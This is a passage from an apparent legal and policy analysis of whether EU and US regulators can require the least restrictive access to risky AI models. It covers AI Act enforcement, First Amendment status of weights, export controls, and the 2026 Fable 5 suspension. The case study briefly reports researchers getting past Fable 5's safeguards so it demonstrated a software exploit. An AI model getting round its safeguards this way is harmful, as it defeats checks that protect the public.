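This test can give a different answer from a least-restrictive-measure requirement. In the first section's example, an open API with a classifier left a risk of 4, vetting left 2, and the tolerance was 5. Suppose the Commission orders vetting. If its aim is to keep the risk at or below 5, the open API achieves that too, so the order is unnecessary. If its aim is to reduce the risk as far as it reasonably can, the open API is less effective than vetting, and the order passes the second step. The developer can then defeat the order only at the third step, by showing that excluding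 most users is clearly out of proportion to the benefit of reducing the risk from 4 to 2.

The EU test therefore matches the requirement only if someone first sets how much risk is acceptable. The AI Act aims for a "high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights, which doesn't establish whether a risk of 4 is acceptable.

### How much courts defer

In *Fedesa*, the judges would have overturned the ban only if it had been "manifestly inappropriate", because the treaties gave the legislature political responsibility for farm policy. They declined to investigate the evidence that the hormones were safe. National authorities disagreed about the danger, and that was enough to leave the choice to the legislature. (The WTO's Appellate Body was less deferential. In 1998 it ruled against the related ban on imported meat because the EU hadn't based it on a proper risk assessment.)

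Max-EuP 2012's *Principle of Proportionality* describes the same lenient standard in a 1994 judgment on banana imports. It also reports a long-standing criticism that the court neglects the third step, balancing. If that criticism is right, a developer who loses at the second step because nobody has set a tolerance can't expect to do much better at the third.

A challenge to the AI Act itself, or to a future amendment banning some open-weight models, would probably face this standard. Orders about a single model are different because they come from the Commission, not the legislature. Courts still defer to the Commission's technical judgement, but they check how it reached its decision.

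Mougan and colleagues cite *Technische Universität München*, a 1991 judgment in which the court accepted that the Commission needs a "power of appraisal" in complex technical evaluations. But the Commission lost that case. It had refused to let the university import an electron microscope duty-free, saying a European company made an equivalent one. The court held the refusal invalid because nobody had shown that the Commission's experts knew the relevant sciences, the university had not been able to present its case, and the Commission's reasons were inadequate.

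A developer challenging an order to vet its customers would therefore probably do better to argue that the Commission never properly examined the open API than to ask judges to estimate its risk themselves. Customers would find it harder to sue, because a company can challenge an order addressed to it, but its customers generally have to show that the order concerns them directly and individually. That is difficult for one customer among millions.

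### What the AI Act requires of developers

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the definition in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, be able to spread at scale, and significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

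The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export rules. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

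The protection duty is based on Article 55, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reprints. Developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. But the article does not limit how much risk may remain afterwards, as a full protection duty would need to do.

Publishing the weights doesn't remove this duty. Article 53 excuses developers of open-source models from some documentation, but under the European Commission's *Recital 104*, an open licence isn't a sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk from its obligations. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), make the same distinction. The exemption gives developers of weaker models a small incentive to publish, but it doesn't cover the models whose openness is most disputed.

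### Must the Commission try mitigation first?

Under European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a developer to

1. comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU,
2. mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU, or
3. restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

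These requests are effectively orders, because the Act lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores one. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to try these measures in order. Read literally, it makes mitigation harder to order than withdrawal, because only mitigation depends on what an evaluation has found. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first, but it doesn't have to. If the developer offers during that dialogue to mitigate the risk, the Commission may either make the offer binding and close the case or refuse it.

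Proportionality partly fills this gap. Suppose the developer sells the hacking model through an open API without a classifier. The risk is 7, and the Commission has said it will accept 5, so it orders the developer to withdraw the model. The developer replies that it can install a classifier within a week and reduce the risk to 4. If the evidence supports the developer, withdrawal is more onerous than necessary, except perhaps during that week. The Commission would have to explain why the classifier wasn't enough, and a court could annul the order if the Commission had ignored the offer.

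The Commission doesn't have to try mitigation before restricting access, but it must consider mitigation and choose it if equally effective. In an emergency, it can restrict access first, since a classifier that takes two months to build provides no protection in the meantime. A proportionate order would end once the classifier worked. The Commission can also rely on the precautionary principle, which lets EU authorities act before the science is complete.

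The Commission seems to regard restriction as a last resort. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September that the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). His statement suggests how officials intend to use the power, but it doesn't bind them.

A recital in the Act, reprinted by Springlex (2024), also gives developers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general product rules. Under those rules, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before acting. A developer could use that time to propose a milder safeguard.

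### The code of practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote its safety chapter. Under *Article 55*, companies that follow neither the code nor a recognised European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code.

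The code requires each signatory to decide how much systemic risk is acceptable and to justify its criteria. The signatory must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must also add a safety margin for problems with the assessment, such as tests that miss some of the model's capabilities or users who bypass the safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again before proceeding.

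Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the company distributes the model, and must hold up against people who fine-tune it. The code's examples include filtering training data, screening requests and answers, and staging access. A company might limit its API to vetted users at first, widen access as monitoring produces evidence, or delay publishing the weights. It can choose freely among these as long as the remaining risk is acceptable.

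CSET describes the chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. The chapter sets no upper limit on how much a company can restrict access. Under the code, the developer of the hacking model could choose the open API with a classifier, vetting or no release at all. The developer must report to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable, but it needn't explain why a milder safeguard wouldn't have been enough.

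Two recitals in the code come closer to a least-restrictive-measure requirement. One encourages methods that reduce a specific risk while preserving useful abilities, such as biosecurity safeguards that don't unduly weaken a model's help with medicine. Anthropic's narrower biology classifier for Fable 5 is an example. But the recital only encourages such methods, so a signatory that kept the broader block wouldn't breach the code. The other recital calls for proportionality in how closely a company must assess and document its risks, not in how much access users get.

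The code also has a marginal-risk rule, but it applies only to security. A company needn't follow the code's security commitment, which protects models against theft, among other things, if a more capable model is already available for download. The drafters could have written a similar rule for access, requiring companies to relax a restriction once it no longer prevented anything.

### Applying a method for choosing tests

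Mougan and colleagues turn the three steps into a method for deciding which tests of a model a regulator may require. A test is suitable if it provides enough information about a particular risk. How much it provides depends on how realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous the test is. A test is necessary if no less burdensome test provides at least as much information. The tests that pass form a curve called the Pareto frontier, along which a regulator can get more information only by imposing a greater burden. Balancing means choosing a point on this curve.

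Their example compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the code containing a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real attacks. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. None of the three replaces the others, so a regulator might start with the cheapest and require a more demanding test only if the results are worrying.

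To apply the method to access, a regulator would consider risk reduction instead of information, and lost access instead of the burden of testing. The table shows this for the hacking model, with a tolerance of 5 and one extra option.

| Option | Residual risk | Suitable? | Necessary for its level of safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 9 | No | Not considered |
| Open API with a classifier | 4 | Yes | Yes |
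| API for all vetted organisations | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| API for vetted large companies only | 2 | Yes | No, because the wider vetted API is as safe |
| No release | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The method rules out the API for large companies because it shuts out small ones without reducing the risk. Three options remain, and a regulator has to choose between them by balancing safety against access. A least-restrictive-measure requirement would instead oblige the regulator to choose the open API. Proportionality would also allow vetting, or even no release, if the extra safety were worth the lost access. That flexibility might be valuable when the risk estimates are poor, but it makes the regulator's decision harder to predict or challenge.

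The regulator would also have to change how it measures burden. Mougan and colleagues mainly measure a test's burden on the developer in money, staff and disruption, although they also consider its effect on users. They would weigh that burden against the company's size. When access is restricted, users who lose the model bear most of the burden, and their loss is the same whether the developer is large or small.

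The sequence might also need to change. A regulator can begin with the lightest testing option and order a more demanding test later, but it can't begin with the lightest option for access to weights because publication is irreversible.

### Could the EU order a developer to open a model?

Under Article 93, the Commission can reduce access to a model but can't widen it, so it couldn't order the maker of the harmless recipe converter to publish the model's weights. To require wider access, the EU would need new legislation, which would have to respect its Charter of Fundamental Rights.

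Article 16 of the Charter recognises the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property. The EU may regulate how owners use their property if the general interest requires it, but it may take property away only in the public interest and with fair compensation. Any limit on either right must have a basis in law, be proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact.

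These rights do not rule out compulsory access. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a pay-TV company had exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria. EU law required it to let other broadcasters use short extracts, but only in general news programmes, and to charge them no more than the extra cost of providing access. The Court of Justice upheld this narrow duty because it served the public's access to information.

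Competition law can go further. In 2007 another EU court largely upheld a Commission decision ordering Microsoft to disclose technical information that rivals needed to make their server software work with Windows. But these orders require exceptional circumstances, such as rivals being unable to compete effectively without the information. The fact that a company could safely publish its model's weights doesn't meet that condition by itself.

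An order to publish weights would take much more from a company than either of these. Sky kept its exclusive right to broadcast the matches, whereas a developer that published its weights would permanently lose control of a very expensive asset. A court might treat this as taking property, in which case the EU would owe compensation. The order would also have to be proportionate. If a cheaper API would give users nearly everything they needed, an order to publish the weights would probably be unnecessary.

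A requirement to give vetted researchers access to a hosted model for a reasonable fee would be easier to defend. The EU's Digital Services Act already makes the largest online platforms give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks. The AI code similarly requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. But signatories choose the form of access, which can be an API, and the evaluators look for risks, so most other users gain nothing directly.

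The least intrusive way to introduce a restraint duty would be to require developers to give reasons. A company that cited safety when it withheld a model would have to tell the AI Office which milder safeguards it had considered and why they weren't enough. This would interfere little with the freedom to conduct a business, though companies could avoid the requirement by citing commercial reasons instead.

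### Enforcement so far

The duties on model developers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models that were on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the AI Office's powers, which include requesting documents, running its own evaluations, demanding corrections and fining companies.

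The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

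Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It stressed that the requests didn't mean anyone had broken the law. If the replies are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, which could provide the evidence it needs to order mitigation.

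As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have ordered any developer to mitigate a risk or restrict a model under Article 93. In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Regnier told reporters that the AI Act was "fully enforced", although the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Nobody has yet tested in court how seriously the Commission must consider milder measures before it restricts a model.

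Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. A start-up that lost access to a model could use them to report a breach of the Act, but restricting a model that would be safe to share isn't a breach.

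## Can US regulators impose the requirement?

US regulators can't currently impose the requirement on developers because no federal statute gives an agency general power to approve or refuse the release of an AI model. Congress would have to create that power first. It is less settled whether the requirement already binds regulators themselves. If courts treat model weights as speech, the First Amendment could require the government to use the least restrictive means even if no statute mentions it; otherwise, the government would have much more discretion over how to restrict access.

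### A voluntary review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a federal review of powerful models before release. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

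Nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and agencies keep whatever powers they have under other statutes.

Officials finalised the review framework in August but don't plan to publish it. It apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Mark MacCarthy objects to this exclusion in Tech Policy Press. He points out that Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a test and that Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. He sees no reason why publishing the weights should excuse Meta from the same checks. If he is right about what the framework covers, it exempts open-weight releases, which developers can't reverse the way they can closed ones.

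MacCarthy also calls the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses might face export controls. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes it as a "de facto" licensing system. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI agreed to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, with the government approving each customer's access. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards once most of an industry has joined.

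A restraint duty would be hard to apply to an arrangement like this. Developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold, and outsiders can't check whether approving customers one by one restricts access more than necessary. If a company agrees to a restriction, its customers may have no government order to challenge in court.

### What export controls reach

The government's strongest existing power over models comes from export law. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send certain technology abroad, or to release technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, which is called a "deemed export". It can impose a licence requirement on a single company by confidential letter, as it did in June for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

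Giving a foreign national the weights is probably a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Letting them use a hosted model probably isn't, because they send a prompt and get an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model by training another on its answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it (Harvard Law Review). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, however, Rozenshtein (2026) called the government's legal authority for the June order plausible.

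Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available to the public. If the department told a developer that it needed a licence to export a model's weights, the developer would need one to send them to a single vetted university in France, but apparently not to post them online for anyone to download, because publication takes them outside the rules. The exemption protects free access to information, but here it would make the riskier release easier.

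In November 2026 the department formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the deletions include ECCN 4E091, the export category for model weights. Little changed in practice, because the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. But the department no longer has a listed control on weights, so to restrict them it would have to create a new category or write to companies individually. Restoring the old category wouldn't stop an open release, because it exempted published weights.

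The same November rule tightened controls on hardware. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer has published weights, export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a plausible one, since a shortage limits who can run a very large model for many users, though not who can download it.

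An agency that relied on a broad reading of its existing powers to create a licensing system would probably lose in court. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency exercises a power of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass new legislation, and they worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) thinks that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

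### State laws on frontier models

California and New York have laws on frontier models, but these mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes the largest developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new frontier models when they release them and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It doesn't let officials block a release.

Both states considered prohibiting developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, included such a prohibition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar one in its RAISE Act in 2025, then dropped it in amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul. Either prohibition would have been a protection duty, though "unreasonable" would have left the tolerance unclear. Neither state has tried to stop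 developers from restricting safe models.

A state that limited releases might also face opposition from the federal government. Ropes & Gray notes that a December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, and that the White House proposed a single national standard in March 2026.

### Are weights speech?

The free-speech argument about weights began with encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required him to get a government licence first. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that his source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The panel explicitly didn't decide whether object code was speech too. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never finished,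 so it isn't binding, although other courts have used its reasoning.

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights are more like object code, because people don't communicate with each other in billions of numbers and even a skilled engineer can't read them. He borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Taking one apart is the best way to learn how it works, but giving someone a padlock still isn't speech. If an act counted as speech whenever people could learn from it, robbing a bank would be speech too.

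Mark and Scher class the sharing of model weights as conduct, as do Trevino and Nikolich (2026) in *Securing the Weights*. But Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. He treats weights as data that represent a huge collection of human writing, which engineers have selected so that the model will describe the world in a certain way. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognised that a company can express itself by curating other people's speech, even with algorithms. It doesn't matter to him that nobody can read weights directly, since nobody can read the file of a digital photograph either. (He limits the argument to language models and doesn't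 apply it to models of, say, protein folding.)

One weakness of the photograph comparison is that software turns the file back into the picture the photographer took, whereas a language model can produce contradictory answers that its developer has never seen. Paradis accepts that weights don't usually convey discrete ideas, but replies that the Constitution protects music without words. Music still differs from weights, because a composer chooses the notes.

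His argument about curation is stronger, because developers do make deliberate choices about training data. But not every rule about weights regulates those choices. A law against publishing any model that can shut down a power grid would apply whether the developer had trained it on Fox News or MSNBC.

Rozenshtein also allows that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. Similarly, the government couldn't ban a video game on the ground that its object code isn't speech, because players have a right to the game itself. But he argues that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That argument is less persuasive for a researcher who studies a model's internals, or a hospital that can't send records to an outside server.

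A court could therefore decide that weights aren't speech and still have to consider users' rights. Bartholdi (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, including a model's answers. Salib thinks a model's answers aren't protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating. But he accepts that the First Amendment still applies, though less stringently, when the government regulates listening or tools for speech, such as loudspeakers.

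### What each level of scrutiny demands

The outcome of this dispute matters because it decides how closely a court will examine a restriction.

| Level of scrutiny | When it might apply | What must be shown | Least restrictive means required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Weights are speech, and the rule targets what they express | The government must show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it | Yes |
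| Intermediate | The rule targets what a model can do, and burdens speech only incidentally | The government must show a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a rule that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary | No |
| Rational basis | Publishing weights is conduct, and the rule burdens nobody's speech | The challenger must show that the rule has no reasonable link to a legitimate aim | No |

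The Supreme Court doesn't apply intermediate scrutiny as a least-restrictive-measure requirement, although the test's usual wording, which Paradis gives, is that a restriction on speech must be "no greater than necessary". In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), New York City made performers at a Central Park bandshell use the city's sound equipment and technician. An appeals court ruled against the city because the city could have controlled the noise less intrusively. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the city needed to show only that it would control noise less effectively without the rule, and that the rule didn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

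The Court took the same approach in *TikTok v. Garland*. The Nation (2025) reported that the Court upheld a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or have it removed from US platforms. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and didn't require Congress to choose the milder measures that TikTok proposed, such as limits on sharing data.

The government can still lose under this test. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept most people 35 feet away from the entrances of abortion clinics. The state hadn't shown that it seriously tried measures that burdened much less speech, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors. The test is close to Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement, which lets a country's measure stand unless an alternative is significantly less restrictive. But under the First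 Amendment, the government has the burden of proof.

### A ban on publishing weights

Suppose Congress bans publishing the weights of the imaginary hacking model, which had a risk of 9 with open weights and 4 behind an open API with a classifier.

Under strict scrutiny, the government could easily show a compelling interest in preventing attacks on hospitals and power grids. It would then have to prove that milder options wouldn't work, such as publishing a version trained without hacking data or letting vetted laboratories download the full one. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court kept a law restricting online pornography on hold because the government hadn't shown that filtering software in people's homes would protect children less well. Nobody has good evidence yet about frontier-scale models trained on filtered data, and under this test that uncertainty would count against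 the ban.

Paradis notes that restrictions on speech have sometimes survived strict scrutiny in national security cases. But a court would want more than a general fear of misuse to uphold one.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government wouldn't have to rule out every alternative. It could argue that the ban clearly reduces the risk and that people can still use the model through the API. The developer's best reply might be that the ban achieves nothing. In such cases, the Supreme Court has required evidence that the harm is real and that the rule will materially reduce it. If an equally capable Chinese model is available to download, the government may not be able to show that the ban would materially reduce the harm.

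Neither test specifies how much risk is acceptable, so a court can't say whether a less restrictive option is safe enough unless the statute sets a risk tolerance. The same is true under EU proportionality. Setting a tolerance would make Congress's restrictions easier to challenge, which might be a reason for Congress not to set one.

The CDT (2024), a digital-rights organisation, advised the government that it might need to tailor policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. That is still sensible advice while the courts haven't settled which test applies, because a carefully limited rule is more likely to be upheld under any of the possible tests.

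### An order to add a classifier

An order to put a classifier on the API restricts access much less than a ban on weights, because people could still publish, download and modify the model. However, the order might face a stricter constitutional test. A rule about weights can cover every model above a certain level of capability, regardless of its output, but a classifier has to distinguish between subjects, so the government would be telling a company which questions its model must not answer.

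Bartholdi argues that *Moody* protects an AI company's choice of guardrails as a form of editorial control. If he is right, the order might have to survive strict scrutiny. *Ward* is less useful to the government here because the city's technician controlled the volume, but the city left the mix of sounds to the performers.

The government would have some good replies. Courts have let it punish people for distributing instructions for crimes, and Paradis thinks that laws against AI systems producing instructions for making illegal drugs or for murder-for-hire would have legal support. The commands an AI agent sends to break into a server are also hard to describe as speech. An order limited to working attacks and instructions for making weapons would therefore have a fair chance of being upheld.

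The government would find it much harder to impose a broad block, such as the one Anthropic first put on nearly all biology questions in Fable 5. Anthropic later built a narrower classifier, which a challenger could use as evidence that the broad block wasn't necessary. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so Anthropic was free to choose the broad block, and a biologist who loses access to a model can't invoke the amendment against a private company.

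Congress could reduce the problem by setting a tolerance and letting each developer decide how to meet it. A developer could then use a classifier, check its customers' identities or monitor their accounts more closely, and the government wouldn't be dictating the model's answers. But if only one of these safeguards met the tolerance, the developer could argue that it had no real choice.

### Licensing before release

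A licensing law would stop publication before a court had found anything wrong with it, which lawyers call a prior restraint. The free-speech protections that Vagle wants in any licensing regime would matter here.

Mark and Scher expect courts to permit government approval of weight releases and API access as an "administrative" prior restraint, partly because such a system has procedures that protect developers. They think a law that classified AI research papers would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Congress should therefore keep papers and training code out of any licensing law for weights.

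The leading case on what a licensing procedure must include is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about film censorship. The Supreme Court ruled that a censor who wanted to stop a film had to go to court within a short fixed period and prove the case there, and that the court had to decide promptly.

These conditions conflict with the model clause proposed earlier, which requires a developer to prove that publishing its weights would keep risk within the tolerance. If weights are speech, the government might instead have to prove that publication would push risk above the tolerance. The developer could then publish whenever the evidence was unclear, as under Buytaert's test.

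Congress could soften this by requiring developers to hand over their test results and let government laboratories run their own tests, so the government could at least gather evidence. A court might also apply looser rules to a licence that depends on a model's capabilities rather than the content of its output. The Supreme Court did something similar in 2002 for permits to hold events in Chicago's parks.

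### Right-to-compute laws

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 already imposes a duty of restraint on regulators. It protects people's ability to own and use computational resources for lawful purposes. The state may restrict this ability only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which the act defines as one that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. Computational resources include software and machine-learning systems, so a Montana resident could object to a state ban on running an open-weight model without having to prove that weights are speech.

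The act doesn't bind the federal government, and Montana's legislature can amend it or pass exceptions. It protects owning and using computational resources, so it isn't clear how much it would help a company that wanted to publish a model. It also contains no protection duty, so the state could leave a dangerous model unrestricted without breaching the act.

Congress could adopt a similar rule for federal agencies, as it has done for religious freedom. Under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, the federal government may substantially burden a person's religious practice only if doing so is the least restrictive means of furthering a compelling interest. An equivalent law on access to AI would give courts a clear test even if the dispute over speech remained unsettled. But if the law required agencies to prove that every milder option would be inadequate, it could become as hard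 to use as the old "least burdensome" rule for asbestos.

### Could the government make a developer grant more access?

None of these laws would help users of the harmless recipe converter whose developer keeps the weights private so it can sell subscriptions. An order to publish the weights would raise two constitutional objections.

One defence is that the requirement compels speech, since the First Amendment also protects people from having to speak. If publishing model weights is speech, a company that wants to keep its weights private can argue that the government mustn't force it to publish them, just as a company that wants to publish can argue that the government mustn't stop it. If Rozenshtein is right that publishing weights is conduct, both arguments are much weaker.

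The other objection is that the weights are property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property and that the government can take it by disclosing it. Weights that a company keeps private are probably trade secrets too. The government might be able to afford compensation for a recipe converter, but a frontier model would cost far more.

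Congress might try to avoid paying by making publication a condition of permission to sell a model. *Monsanto* offers some support for this, because the Court found no taking where pesticide companies had given the Environmental Protection Agency data to register their products, knowing that the agency might disclose it. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where the government wanted farmers to hand over part of their raisin crop, the Court refused to treat permission to sell ordinary produce as a benefit that the government could trade for property. It distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A model that can hack into power stations is more like the pesticides, but regulators would least want the weights of such a model to be published.

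Congress, like the EU, could instead require developers to give reasons when they restrict a model on safety grounds, which would demand much less of them. This option has some support from a March 2026 ruling, in which a federal judge held that California could probably make AI developers, including xAI, publish summaries of their training data. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech that helps customers choose between models.

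Unlike a list of a dataset's sources, though, the claim that a classifier isn't safe enough is partly a judgement, and courts are more sceptical when the government makes companies express opinions. According to Lawfare, disclosure laws have become harder to defend since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law on notices in crisis pregnancy centres. A duty to publish test results and refusal rates would therefore be easier to defend in court than a duty to justify each decision. It would also give outsiders much of the evidence they need to argue that a restriction is excessive.

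### Antitrust protection in exchange for open weights

The Manhattan Institute proposes giving companies antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled, independently evaluated open-weight releases. This would get more models published. Companies that didn't want to publish could decline the protection, which avoids most of the compelled-speech and takings problems.

The schedule matters because American companies publish weights irregularly, so developers who build on open models can't plan around the next release. Many use Chinese models instead. In the year to February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 36.5% for American ones. Regular American releases would also let more cloud companies compete to host the same model, which should push prices down towards the cost of computing.

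A company that accepted the bargain could still keep its best models private, even if they were safe enough to publish. The bargain also doesn't help people who are denied access to an API. And companies would accept it only if they valued the antitrust protection enough, which a company earning billions from a closed model might not.

The institute accepts that the published models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to release and unlikely to expose the companies' intellectual property. It believes that a narrow range of models meets these conditions, but the choice of risk tolerance could mean that none do. If the best Chinese open model already exceeds an absolute limit on risk, an American model good enough to replace it probably would too. The evaluators could then approve the American model only by counting just its marginal risk.

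## What does the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 show?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access to two hosted models, and the company switched both off for everyone. No law required the department to choose the least restrictive measure, but the case shows what a regulator would have to explain under such a law.

### From release to return

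Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of vetted partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the Fable 5 release several times, and officials hadn't objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report in which its researchers described getting past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration that evening or the next morning.

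Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that Anthropic was told in a 1 pm call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users lost access by about 10 pm.

In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before the company gave either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

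Lutnick lifted the order in two stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

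### Two accounts of the risk

The government's account comes mostly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the flaw made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or pull the model. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP.

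Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaw as narrow. The company said the technique had revealed a few minor software vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It later tested this more fully, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company ever refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

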